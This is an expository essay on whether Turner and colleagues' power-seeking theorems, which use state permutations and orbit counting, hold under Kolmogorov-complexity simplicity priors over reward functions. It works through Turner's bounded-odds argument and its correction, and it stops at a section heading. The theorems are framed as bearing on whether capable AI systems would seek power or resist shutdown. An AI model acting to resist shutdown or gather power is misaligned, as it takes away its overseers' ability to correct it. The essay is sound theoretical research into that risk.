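# Do power-seeking theorems based on state permutations hold under simplicity priors over reward functions?

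## Rewards, state permutations and simplicity priors

Power-seeking theorems are results about reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents acting to collect a numerical reward. They show, roughly, that in many environments an action that keeps options open is best for at least as many reward functions as an action that closes options off. Shutdown closes off nearly all of an agent's options, so people cite the theorems when arguing about whether capable AI systems would resist it.

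The best-known of these theorems appear in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had argued informally that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their final goals, and Turner and colleagues wanted a version they could prove. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results from perfectly optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures.

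"At least as many" is a count that weights every reward function equally. A simplicity prior, which comes from algorithmic information theory, is a probability distribution that gives more weight to whatever a short computer program can specify. Whether the power-seeking results hold under such a prior depends on the details of both the power-seeking theory and algorithmic information theory.

### Candy now, or a choice later

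Turner and colleagues work with finite Markov decision processes. Such a process has finitely many states and actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number R(s) to each state s, which the agent receives for every time step it spends there. A policy picks an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy does better.

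Since the process never ends, "beats" needs a definition. One option is discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. The other is average reward, the long-run mean per step, which ignores rewards from states the agent only passes through. Turner and colleagues treat average reward as the case γ = 1.

A five-state environment is enough to show most of what follows. An agent at *start* can take candy and stop, or it can wait. From *wait* it chooses between chocolate and a hug, and stops there. Candy, chocolate and hug are terminal states, meaning that the agent stays put forever and collects the same reward at each step. Under average reward only these three numbers matter. If they are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are six possibilities:

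| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | wait |

Waiting is best in four of the six cases. The proportion is the same when all five states get distinct rewards. Across all 120 ways of assigning them, candy is best in 40 and waiting in 80.

Turner and colleagues also define a quantity they call POWER, which measures how much a state lets an agent do:

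POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V_R(s, γ) is the discounted total reward that an optimal policy for R collects from s onwards, and E averages over a bounded distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control. The factor in front converts the total into a per-step figure that stays bounded as γ approaches 1. So POWER is how well the agent could do per step from s, averaged over the goals it might have. If each state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, the candy state has POWER 1/2, the mean of one draw, and the wait state has POWER 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws.

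The action leading to more POWER is often, but not always, the one that more reward functions make optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give an environment where one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet under the same uniform draws the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. This can happen because POWER is a mean, so a few large rewards can raise it, while the chance of being optimal depends only on how often an action is better, not on how much better it is. To keep the two distinct, this section uses *power-seeking reward* for a reward function under which the option-preserving action is strictly better in the situation at hand, *non-power-seeking reward* for one under which the other action is strictly better, and *tie* for one under which both are equally good.

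### Orbits, and what "most" means

A state permutation φ relabels the states. Applying φ to a reward function R produces a new reward function φ·R, which gives state φ(s) the reward that R gives state s. If φ swaps candy and chocolate, and R assigns 5 to candy and 2 to chocolate, then φ·R assigns 2 to candy and 5 to chocolate. An involution is a permutation that is its own inverse, φ = φ⁻¹, so it can only swap pairs of states and leave the rest alone.

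The same φ acts on the agent's options. Turner and colleagues represent an option by a vector with one entry per state, recording the expected discounted number of visits to that state under some policy. The total reward of a policy is the sum, over states, of visits times reward. Permuting the entries of every vector in a set X by φ gives the set φ·X. Two sets are *similar* if some permutation turns one into the other, and X *contains a copy of* X′ if an involution turns X′ into a subset of X. Because visit counts change with the discount rate γ, the definition for discounted problems requires the same permutation to work at every γ considered.

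The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permuted variants. Turner and colleagues also define orbits for probability distributions over reward functions, where permuting a distribution means permuting every reward function it could produce. A single reward function is the special case of a distribution that puts all its probability on that function.

"Most" then has a precise sense. Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the reward distribution, say the probability that waiting is optimal and the probability that candy is. Then f₁ is at least f₂ *for most distributions* when every distribution D under consideration satisfies

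|{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) > f₂(D′)}| ≥ |{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) < f₂(D′)}|

This differs from the everyday meaning of the word in a few ways. An even split is enough, and ties count on neither side. The inequality also has to hold inside every orbit, which is stronger than holding for the space of reward functions as a whole, since it rules out a special family of goals that escapes the tendency. For example, the reward that gives 1 for candy and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of five members, one for each place the 1 can go. Under average reward, one of them favours candy, two favour waiting, and the two with the 1 on *start* or *wait* are ties. The reward that gives 0 everywhere has an orbit of one member, which is a tie, so the inequality is 0 ≥ 0.

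### The theorems and the swap behind them

Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount rate. It assumes that the visit vectors available after action a contain a copy of those available after action a′. If the agent cannot return to its present state after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ for most bounded distributions. If taking a or a′ (or an exactly equivalent action) is the only way to reach the states that follow them, then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal for most distributions.

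Theorem 6.13 covers average reward. It requires less symmetry because average reward depends only on where the agent ends up, meaning the long-run share of time it spends in each state. Let D and D′ be two sets of such end points, where D contains a copy of D′. Suppose the agent's other worthwhile end points (those that some reward function makes strictly best) share no states with D or D′. Then, for most distributions, ending up in D is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in D′. In both results, if the larger set contains a worthwhile option beyond the copy, the reverse "most" statement is false.

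The candy example satisfies the conditions of theorem 6.13. The involution that swaps candy and chocolate maps {candy} to {chocolate}, so the end points {chocolate, hug} contain a copy of {candy}, with hug left over.

This example does not meet the conditions of proposition 6.9, because the candy route visits two states and the chocolate route three, so no relabelling turns one into the other. At γ = 1/2, leaving out R(start), which both routes share, candy is worth R(candy), and waiting is worth the mean of R(wait) and the better of R(chocolate) and R(hug). Suppose the five states receive the rewards 0, −1, −10, −100 and −1,000 in some order. The gaps are so wide that a single number below R(candy) pulls the mean below it too, so waiting is better only when both numbers in the mean are higher than R(candy). Candy is therefore best in 70 of the 120 variants in the orbit, which shows that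 having more options after waiting does not guarantee that waiting is best in most variants at this discount rate. Adding a state between *start* and candy, such as a shop counter, restores the symmetry. Proposition 6.9 then applies at every γ, because swapping the counter with *wait* and candy with chocolate turns one route into the other.

The core of the proof is short. Let A be the set of visit vectors after the option-closing action, B the set after the option-preserving one, and φ an involution that carries A into B. Write best(A, R) for the highest total reward that any vector in A achieves under R. Relabelling the vectors and the rewards together changes no totals, so best(A, R) = best(φ·A, φ·R). Now let R be non-power-seeking, which means best(A, R) > best(B, R). Then:

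1. best(B, φ·R) ≥ best(φ·A, φ·R), because φ·A is part of B.
2. best(φ·A, φ·R) = best(A, R), by relabelling.
3. best(A, R) > best(B, R), by assumption.
4. best(B, R) ≥ best(φ·A, R), because φ·A is part of B.
5. best(φ·A, R) = best(A, φ·R), by relabelling once more, since φ twice over is no change at all.

These inequalities give best(B, φ·R) > best(A, φ·R), so φ·R is power-seeking. Different reward functions also have different images under φ, because if φ·R₁ = φ·R₂, applying φ again gives R₁ = R₂. The involution therefore maps the non-power-seeking members of an orbit one-to-one into the power-seeking members, so the orbit has at least as many power-seeking members as non-power-seeking ones. Turner and colleagues apply the same chain of inequalities to whole distributions, with side conditions to handle any further actions the agent may have. A *usable permutation* in a given environment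 is an involution that meets the conditions of one of the theorems there.

In the table above, swapping candy and chocolate turns the first row (3, 2, 1) into (2, 3, 1) and the second row (3, 1, 2) into (1, 3, 2). These are two of the four rows that favour waiting. Swapping candy and hug produces the other two, which suggests that environments with many usable permutations give lopsided counts. The theorem itself requires just one permutation, and it guarantees only that at least as many rows favour waiting as don't.

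These results depend on weighting every member of an orbit equally. In a footnote to their definition of "most", Turner and colleagues write that the word implies "we have endowed each orbit with the counting measure", and they add that some members may in practice be more likely than others to be specified as the reward. The relevance of such theorems to real systems is also disputed on other grounds. The philosopher David Thorstad examines their bearing on claims of existential risk in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that predicting bad outcomes requires a view on how an AI will tend to select plans.

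The theorems hold for any distribution over reward functions, including a simplicity prior, but they only describe the prior's orbit. Among all the permuted versions of the prior, at least as many favour the option-preserving action as disfavour it. The simplicity prior is one rather special member of that orbit, and the theorems do not establish which action it favours, so their generality does not get around the footnote.

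### Weight by length of program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, trace the idea to independent work by Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s. Unlike Claude Shannon's older information theory, Kolmogorov complexity assigns an amount of information to an individual object without assuming that a random source produced it.

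Turning program lengths into probabilities requires that no valid program be the beginning of another. The set {0, 10, 110, 111} meets this requirement, but {0, 01} does not, because a machine that has just read a 0 could be at the end of one program or partway through the other. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) credits this prefix version of the theory to Leonid Levin and Péter Gács in 1974 and to Chaitin in 1975. From here on, K(x) means the prefix complexity of x.

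A reward function on a finite environment is a list of numbers, so it can be encoded as a binary string. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, encode a function by listing its values in order. They write each value as a run of ones giving its length, then a zero, then the value itself, and they start the list with a run of ones giving the number of values, then a zero. The reward function that assigns 1 to candy and 0 to the other four states becomes 111110 100 101 100 100 100, which is 21 bits. K(R) is the length of the shortest program that prints this string. For five states, most of that length is overhead. For a million states, the program can be far shorter than the list. A program for "1 on even-numbered states, 0 on odd ones" needs a loop and a few dozen bits for the number of states, while the list takes millions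 of bits.

(Everitt and colleagues let the program read the function's domain and range at no cost. Plain K(R) gives nothing away for free. That looks like bookkeeping, but it starts to matter once environments grow.)

Turner and colleagues allow any real numbers as rewards, but most real numbers can't be computed by any program. A simplicity prior gives weight only to reward functions that some finite program can compute, such as those with rational values. If a program can compute R, then a program can also compute any permuted variant of R, so the prior gives weight to either every reward function in an orbit or none of them.

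The simplicity prior gives R a weight proportional to 2^−K(R), so a reward function with a 20-bit shortest program gets 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 30 bits. This is very different from counting every reward function equally. If rewards are 0 or 1 on 1,000 states, there are 2^1,000 reward functions but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one reward function in 1,024 has a description that short. A uniform distribution therefore puts nearly all its weight on reward functions with little or no pattern, while the simplicity prior favours the rare ones that have a pattern.

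### Three facts about the prior

K depends on the machine that runs the programs, but the invariance theorem limits how much. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that for any two universal prefix-free machines there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that the two values of K(x) differ by at most c. This is because each machine can run a fixed-length interpreter for the other.

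The constant matters more here than it does for long strings and asymptotic results, where people in the field often ignore it without harm. A constant number of bits changes a reward's weight by a constant factor, and 100 bits is a factor of 2^100. The constant also need not affect all rewards equally. For example, we can modify an ordinary universal machine so that on the input 0 it prints the candy reward (1 for candy, 0 elsewhere), and on the input 1 followed by p it does whatever the ordinary machine does with p. The modified machine is still universal and prefix-free. The complexity of every other reward function rises by one bit, while that of the candy reward falls to a single bit, so its weight is 1/2.

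The second fact is Kraft's inequality. If no program is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p, where |p| is the length of p, is at most 1. For the set {0, 10, 110, 111}, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The general proof uses an infinite sequence of bits generated by fair coin flips. The probability that the sequence begins with p is 2^−|p|. No sequence begins with two different programs, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to at most 1.

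The weights 2^−K(R), one per reward function, therefore also sum to at most 1. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* points out that they sum to less than 1, so strictly speaking they are not probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi assign the missing probability to an extra "undefined" outcome, while Everitt and colleagues divide each weight by the total. Dividing preserves the ratios between weights, and comparing power-seeking with non-power-seeking rewards requires only these ratios.

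Why 2^−K, though, and not some other decreasing function of K? The answer is the coding theorem, which Levin proved in 1974. Feed a universal machine with coin flips and let m(x) be the probability that it prints x and halts. Every program for x contributes to m(x), long ones included. Suppose the shortest takes 10 bits, and there are two more of 12 bits and one of 13. Together they give 2^−10 + 2 × 2^−12 + 2^−13, which is 1.625 times the contribution of the shortest alone. The theorem says that this multiplier stays below a fixed bound for all x, however many long programs x has:

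2^−K(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ c × 2^−K(x)

The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program for x is one of those that contribute to m(x). For the right-hand one, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sketches the standard argument. Because the weights m(x) sum to at most 1, the converse of Kraft's inequality gives a prefix code in which x has a codeword of about −log₂ m(x) bits. A codeword plus a decoder of fixed length is a program for x, so K(x) exceeds −log₂ m(x) by at most a constant. If many long programs together give x a high probability, x must therefore also have a short program. No program can compute m exactly, only approximate it from below, so *Information vs Dimension* (2024) uses a version of Kraft's inequality that builds the code step by step as the approximations improve.

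Weighting reward functions by 2^−K(R) is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to typing a program at random and taking the reward function it outputs. Everitt and colleagues justify this prior by arguing that if we assume only that some computer program generated a function, a uniform prior over programs is more natural than a uniform prior over functions. This is a reasonable argument for using the prior to express ignorance, but it does not show that the goals of any actual AI system follow such a distribution.

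### A count and a weighting

The proof of the power-seeking theorems pairs each non-power-seeking reward function R with a power-seeking one, φ·R, where φ permutes the states. If every reward function counts equally, the two members of each pair cancel, and any unpaired power-seeking reward functions put power-seeking in the majority. Under a simplicity prior, the members of a pair can have very different weights. In a large environment, R might assign reward 1 to a block of states that a short formula picks out, while φ scatters that block across the state space in a pattern with no short description. R is then much simpler than φ·R, and could outweigh a great many of its power-seeking permutations.

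Two different claims could still be true, and discussions of this subject tend to run them together.

The *bounded-odds claim* is that non-power-seeking rewards outweigh power-seeking ones by at most some stated factor C:

weight of non-power-seeking rewards ≤ C × weight of power-seeking rewards

The *majority claim* is that power-seeking rewards hold more than half of the total weight.

The bounded-odds claim is much weaker than the majority claim. With C = 1,000, it allows power-seeking rewards to have as little as 1/1,001 of the two classes' combined weight. Ties widen the gap, because the bounded-odds claim excludes them, as Turner and colleagues' "most" does, while the majority claim must count them in the total. Some of the simplest rewards are ties. For example, the reward that is 0 everywhere is a tie in every environment and probably has one of the shortest programs.

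On the rigged machine, the candy reward has weight 1/2 and all the other reward functions together have less than 1/2, so the majority claim is false for that machine. It therefore doesn't hold for all universal machines, though it might hold for those that nobody has tampered with. The bounded-odds claim still holds, but the bound is weak. Suppose the ordinary machine needs 30 bits to print the reward that pays 1 for chocolate and 0 elsewhere. The rigged machine needs at most 31, so power-seeking rewards have a total weight of at least 2^−31. Non-power-seeking rewards have a total weight of at most 1, by Kraft's inequality. The odds against power-seeking are therefore no worse than 2^31 to 1, or about two billion to one.

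The same reasoning yields some finite factor C in any environment where at least one power-seeking reward has a program, so how informative the bounded-odds claim is depends on the size of C. A usable permutation φ is one way to limit C. A program for R and a description of φ are enough to produce φ·R, so the shortest program for φ·R can exceed the shortest program for R by only about the length of that description. How much of the theorem carries over therefore depends on how many bits it takes to describe φ and whether that number stays the same as the environment changes.

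## The argument from one simple permutation, and its correction

In 2021 Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argued that a simplicity prior can favour non-power-seeking rewards only to a limited extent, because every such reward has a power-seeking variant whose program is only slightly longer. Turner was responding to the hope that reasonably simple goals would mostly be harmless because a programmer would have to make a special effort to write down a power-seeking reward. Most of the argument is correct, but Turner was wrong to claim that the variant's program is only slightly longer.

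### The argument in four steps

Write P for the total weight of the power-seeking rewards under the simplicity prior, and N for the total weight of the non-power-seeking ones. The argument goes:

1. The environment has a usable permutation φ.
2. For every reward function R, K(φ·R) ≤ K(R) + K(φ) + c, where c is a number of bits that depends only on the universal machine.
3. φ turns every non-power-seeking reward into a power-seeking one, and never turns two different rewards into the same one.
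4. Therefore P ≥ 2^−(K(φ) + c) × N.

The conclusion is the bounded-odds claim with C = 2^(K(φ) + c).

Step 1 is an assumption about the environment that can fail. The candy environment satisfies it because swapping candy and chocolate is usable there. But φ has to match the probabilities in the agent's options exactly, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make this hard. Suppose that choosing chocolate leads to chocolate 90% of the time and an empty box otherwise, that choosing the hug leads to a hug 80% of the time and a handshake otherwise, and that candy is certain. Relabelling the states can turn "candy for certain" into "chocolate for certain", but not into a 90% chance of chocolate. So no permutation is usable for comparing candy with waiting, and the argument can't be made.

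Step 2 holds because a machine can run two programs one after the other. Suppose a fixed piece of code q is followed by the shortest program for R and then the shortest program for φ, which prints a list of where each state goes. The code q runs both programs, moves each reward to its new state and prints the result, φ·R. No valid program is the beginning of another, so q can find where the program for R ends without a separator. The combined program has |q| + K(R) + K(φ) bits, so K(φ·R) ≤ K(R) + K(φ) + c, where c = |q|. The same q works for every reward function, permutation and environment.

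(There is a small saving available. By the time q gets to the program for φ, it already has R, and can read the number of states off it. So K(φ) can be replaced by the length of the shortest description of φ given the number of states.)

Because φ is its own inverse, the inequality also holds with R and φ·R swapped: K(R) ≤ K(φ·R) + K(φ) + c. The weights of R and φ·R therefore differ by a factor of at most 2^(K(φ) + c).

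Step 3 comes from the proof of the power-seeking theorems, in which φ maps each non-power-seeking reward to a different power-seeking one. That proof compares two actions, but most agents have more. We might therefore want a stricter definition, on which a reward is non-power-seeking if the option-closing action is among the best of all available actions and the option-preserving action is not. Turner and colleagues prove a lemma in their appendix that covers this case. The lemma is about the probability that each action is optimal when the reward is drawn from a distribution. If the distribution puts all its probability on a single reward function R, each of these probabilities is either 0 or 1. The lemma then implies that if only the option-closing action of the two is optimal under R, only the option-preserving one is optimal under φ·R. This requires φ to map the agent's other worthwhile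 options onto themselves, which the theorems' side conditions ensure. Rewards that make some third action better than both belong to neither class.

Step 4 is a sum. Write k for the total cost K(φ) + c, and leave out the prior's normalising factor, which is the same on both sides. Then:

P ≥ Σ 2^−K(φ·R) ≥ Σ 2^−(K(R) + k) = 2^−k × N

Both sums run over the non-power-seeking rewards R. The first inequality holds because the partners φ·R are distinct power-seeking rewards, so their combined weight is part of P. The second follows from step 2.

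If there are no ties, P and N make up the whole prior, and power-seeking rewards hold at least 1/(1 + 2^k) of the weight:

| Total cost k | Worst odds against power-seeking | Guaranteed share, if there are no ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 5 bits | 32 to 1 | 3% |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 to 1 | about one in a million |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 to 1 | about one in 10^30 |

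Even a permutation that added no complexity would guarantee only half, so no single permutation, however simple, is enough to prove the majority claim.

### Why this is a floor and not an estimate

The actual share can be far larger than the guaranteed one in a million. Suppose the candy environment has three reward functions, each of which pays 1 for a different one of the three endings and 0 everywhere else. On an ordinary machine their programs should have about the same length, say 30 bits, since they differ only in where the 1 goes. The two power-seeking rewards (chocolate and hug) then have two thirds of the weight among these three. If the swap takes 20 bits in total, the bound still guarantees only one part in a million.

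The bound is loose for two reasons. The proof treats the chocolate reward as a program that writes the candy reward and then swaps candy and chocolate, but a direct program is 20 bits shorter. The proof also leaves out the hug reward, which isn't the partner of any non-power-seeking reward because the swap leaves it unchanged. Turner guessed that the bound was loose by at least several orders of magnitude, and suggested that the many other usable permutations would strengthen it.

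One advantage of the slack is that nobody needs to know K(φ) exactly. No program can compute K(φ) in general, but the length of any explicit program for φ is an upper limit on it, and so gives a valid, though lower, floor.

Still, the floor can't be raised to a fixed level for all universal machines. Suppose the rigged machine that prints the candy reward on input 0 requires 20 ones before any other program, instead of a single 1. The candy reward still has weight 1/2, but everything else together now has at most 2^−20. The odds against power-seeking are at least 2^19 to 1, or about half a million to one. This doesn't contradict the bound, because describing φ also takes 20 more bits on this machine.

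The constant k also measures how much a reward function's complexity can change when the states are listed in a different order. Given a universal machine U, build a second machine that runs the same programs but applies φ to any reward function before printing it. On the second machine, R is exactly as complex as φ·R is on U. Suppose there are no ties, and that power-seeking rewards have only one millionth of the weight on U. Then they have at least 999,999 millionths on the second machine, because φ carries all the non-power-seeking weight over to them. Turner likewise points out that if the lower bound is close to tight, the permuted prior favours power-seeking overwhelmingly. In such an environment, whether the prior favours power-seeking therefore depends almost entirely on how the states are numbered.

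*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that certain kinds of power are convergent goals for an agent whose utility function comes from a permutation-invariant distribution, meaning one that treats all relabellings of the outcomes alike. If one set of options is a relabelled version of another, such an agent is equally likely to choose either. Simplicity priors are not permutation-invariant, so this result doesn't apply to them directly. By step 2, though, they are invariant up to a factor of 2^k, so the two choices are equally likely to within that factor. This bound is still somewhat informative for a 5-bit relabelling, but it gives very little information for a 100-bit one.

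### Ties

The table assumes that there are no ties, but constant rewards, which assign the same value to every state, are always ties. Permuting a constant reward gives back the same function, so the argument can't convert any of its weight into power-seeking weight.

If ties hold a fraction t of the prior, the guaranteed share of the total falls to (1 − t)/(1 + 2^k). With k = 5 and ties at 90%, it is 0.3% and not 3%. (Some ties do become power-seeking. If candy and the hug pay 1 and chocolate pays 0, both first moves are equally good, but after the swap only waiting gets the 1. Constant rewards never move.)

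One commenter tried to use Turner's bound to show that power-seeking goals are more likely than goals aligned with human wishes. Suppose the simplest reward function is 20 bits simpler than the simplest aligned one, and the permutation takes 15 bits to describe. Permuting the simplest function would then give a power-seeking one that is still 5 bits simpler than any aligned one, and so has at least 32 times the weight of each. Turner replied that the simplest reward function is probably constant. A constant function ties all outcomes, so permuting it changes nothing. The argument works only if the 20-bit gap holds for the simplest *non-power-seeking* reward function, which could be considerably more complex.

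### The search that wasn't free

We don't yet have a bound on K(φ). The first version of Turner's argument tried to bound it by brute force, using a program that goes through every permutation of the states, checks each one against the conditions of the power-seeking theorem, and stops at the first that passes. Because the program is the same for every environment, Turner concluded that K(φ) is below a constant that doesn't depend on the environment, and that the odds against power-seeking are also below such a constant.

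A program can carry out the search itself, at least if the transition probabilities are rational numbers. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies. Turner and colleagues show that the discounted number of visits to a state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so a program can check a match at every discount rate at once by comparing coefficients. Checking whether some reward function makes a given end point strictly best is a linear programming problem. The search would take far too long to run in practice, since even 100 states have more than 10^157 permutations, but Kolmogorov complexity measures only a program's length, not its running time.

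To check a permutation, the search program needs a description, E, of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the agent's present state and the two actions under comparison. Turner's argument wrongly treated E as an input that did not count toward the program's length. K(φ) is the length of the shortest program that prints φ with no input, so the program itself must contain E. In the correction, Turner notes that if inputs did not count, every string would be trivially simple, because the program "print the input" would produce it.

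What the search actually proves is that K(φ) ≤ K(E) + c₁, where c₁ is the length of the search code. The guaranteed bound is then

P ≥ 2^−(K(E) + c₁ + c) × N

and it gets weaker as the environment gets more complex.

A commenter had already objected that the program must contain a representation of the whole environment, so the "small constant" can be arbitrarily large. Even in a very simple environment, the representation and the checking code would take far more than 100 bits, which puts the guarantee below 2^−100. The commenter later added that the power-seeking rewards might have more weight than this, but that Turner's proof doesn't show that they do. Turner agreed, withdrew the claim that the constant is independent of the environment, and left open whether another argument could restore it. The revised theorem describes the constant as "reasonably small", which is a hope about particular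 environments that the proof doesn't support in general.

The correction doesn't affect steps 1 to 4. The bound with K(φ) in it still holds if φ has a short description, but the correction removes the argument's reason for thinking that φ always has one.

The guarantee can be very weak, for example when the candy environment is at the end of a maze with 1,000 states. Each state of the maze has two exits that lead to randomly chosen states, so describing all 2,000 exits at about 10 bits each takes about 20,000 bits. Once the agent reaches *start* it can't go back, so under average reward only candy, chocolate and the hug matter, and the same swap still works. But the search uses E, which now includes the whole maze, so it guarantees only 2^−20,000, even though "swap these two states" has a far shorter description.

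The permutation doesn't help here. By Kraft's inequality N is at most 1, so any single power-seeking reward R₀ gives P ≥ 2^−K(R₀) × N. The reward that assigns 1 to the hug and 0 elsewhere can be described with little more than the number of states and the position of the hug, which takes far fewer than 20,000 bits. In general, instead of searching for a usable permutation, a program could search for the first reward function under which the option-preserving action is strictly better. That program would also need E, so it would also take K(E) bits plus a constant. Up to that constant, the corrected guarantee on total weight is therefore no better than one that doesn't use the power-seeking theorems.

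A permutation adds a guarantee within each orbit. Take a reward function on the 1,000-state maze whose values have no pattern, so that describing the values alone, in any order, takes 5,000 bits. Every member of its orbit then takes roughly 5,000 bits or more to describe. Kraft's inequality alone would allow odds of around 2^5,000 to 1 against power-seeking within the orbit, while a permutation that adds at most 20 bits in total to the description limits them to 2^20 to 1. This is closer to what the original theorems offer, since they also hold orbit by orbit. But it requires a φ with a short description, and brute-force search isn't guaranteed to provide one.

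A similar argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) avoids this problem. The paper considers how to infer what someone wants from what they do. An explanation of behaviour consists of a reward function R and a planner, which is a rule for turning rewards into actions. For any explanation that fits a person's behaviour, another with the reward −R fits equally well and has similar complexity. Its planner flips the sign of the reward and then does what the old planner did. A preference for simple explanations therefore doesn't determine whether the person wants R or its opposite. The added complexity is constant here, because flipping a sign takes the same few bits in every environment. Turner's argument instead needs a permutation that fits how the states connect, and specifying it requires information about those connections.

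### If the environment comes free

Turner's original claim is true for a different prior. Let K(R | E) be the length of the shortest program that prints R on a machine that can read E at no cost, and give each reward function a weight proportional to 2^−K(R | E). Now the search can use E without paying for it. Put together the code that runs the program for R, the code that searches for the first usable permutation, and the code that applies it. This gives

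K(φ·R | E) ≤ K(R | E) + c₂

where c₂ is the length of the added code. Steps 3 and 4 go through unchanged, so P ≥ 2^−c₂ × N for every environment that has a usable permutation, with the same c₂ for all of them.

But a constant can be large. The search code must list policies, solve for their visit counts, compare sets of vectors and test which options are worthwhile. If that takes 500 bits, the guarantee is 2^−500 in every environment. We could choose a machine with the search as a built-in instruction, which would shorten the code to a few bits, but this would be rigging the machine again, in the opposite direction from the machine that favours candy. The shortcut through Kraft's inequality also works here, because searching directly for a power-seeking reward also takes a constant number of bits once we don't count the bits needed to describe E.

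The result also depends on ignoring running time. Some measures of complexity add the logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program. Under such a measure, searching all permutations of 100 states could add about 525 bits. This figure grows with the number of states, so c₂ would not be constant unless someone found a faster search. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* also covers measures that include computation time. Its argument is less affected by running time because flipping a sign is fast.

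The appropriate prior depends on how goals are represented. K(R) depends on the list of rewards, not on how the states connect, so two environments with the same 1,000 state labels but different transitions have the same unconditional prior over reward functions. That prior would suit someone who picks a goal knowing only the names of the states.

The conditional prior suits a goal that refers to an existing model of the world. An agent might first learn how its environment works and then have a goal that can be described briefly by referring to what it has learned. Or a designer might write a reward function with access to the simulator's code. For example, "1 on every state the agent can never leave, 0 elsewhere" has a short program in every environment if the program is given E as input. Without E, the program has to specify those states itself, which could take a long list.

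Everitt and colleagues use one intermediate version of the prior, which takes the function's domain and range as given. Here, those are the states and the possible reward values. This saves a few dozen bits in an environment with a million states, but it doesn't take the transitions as given, so it wouldn't rescue the brute-force search.

Conditioning the prior on the environment also doesn't make it favor power-seeking. It makes goals that refer to the agent's options simple to specify, whether they reward closing options or preserving them. "Give reward 1 wherever the option-closing action leads" is as easy to write as "give reward 1 wherever the option-preserving action leads". The conditional prior only stops the guaranteed odds from getting worse as environments grow.

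### Extending the bound to POWER

The bound so far is about which action is best. A similar bound for POWER, the average of how well an agent could do from a state, needs extra assumptions about the rewards.

Let a(R) be the best per-step future reward available from an option-poor state under R, and let b(R) be the same for an option-rich state. In the candy environment under average reward, a(R) is R(candy), and b(R) is the larger of R(chocolate) and R(hug). Each state's POWER is the average over the prior of its best reward, a(R) or b(R). Let w(R) be the prior's weight on R, normalized so that the weights sum to 1.

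In the appendix to their paper, Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER of the option-poor state under any bounded distribution is at most the POWER of the option-rich state under the permuted distribution. For a single reward function this says that a(R) ≤ b(φ·R). With candy and chocolate swapped, for example, b(φ·R) is the larger of R(candy) and R(hug), which can't be less than R(candy). To get back from the permuted prior to the original one, we use step 2 again:

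1. POWER of the option-rich state = Σ w(φ·R) × b(φ·R), since summing over φ·R instead of R only reorders the terms.
2. This is at least Σ w(φ·R) × a(R), because b(φ·R) ≥ a(R).
3. This is at least Σ 2^−k × w(R) × a(R), because w(φ·R) ≥ 2^−k × w(R).
4. And that is 2^−k times the POWER of the option-poor state.

The sums run over every reward function in the prior, so ties need no special treatment here. For example, a constant reward contributes the same amount to both states.

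The third line is only valid if a(R) is never negative, because multiplying both sides of w(φ·R) ≥ 2^−k × w(R) by a negative number reverses the inequality. When a(R) is negative, the bound itself can fail. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 0, and the machine prints the reward "−1 everywhere" on the input 0, so that this reward has at least half the weight. Then both states have POWER of −1/2 or lower. The bound would require the option-rich state to have POWER of at least −2^−k, which is false for any k above 1.

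Rewards also have to be bounded, or POWER might not exist. For each m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is a reward function that gives 2^m in every state. Writing down m takes only slightly more than log₂ m bits, so the weight of these functions falls off little faster than 1/m, while the reward doubles each time. The sum diverges, and POWER is infinite. If we allow negative rewards as well, it becomes infinity minus infinity. This is why Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded distributions, which rules out a simplicity prior over all computable rewards. We have to restrict the prior to something like the rational-valued rewards between 0 and 1. Permuting the states never takes a reward function out of that set, so the proof still works.

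Bounded rewards that go below zero can be handled by measuring from the lowest reward allowed. Adding the same number to every reward adds exactly that number to the POWER of every state, and doesn't change which policies are optimal. If ℓ is the lowest reward allowed, the proof gives

POWER(option-rich) − ℓ ≥ 2^−k × (POWER(option-poor) − ℓ)

This bound is as loose as the one for actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 and k = 5, if the candy state has POWER 1/2, the bound guarantees only that the wait state has POWER of at least 1/64. Under independent uniform rewards, the wait state's POWER was 2/3.

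## What a permutation costs to describe in particular environments

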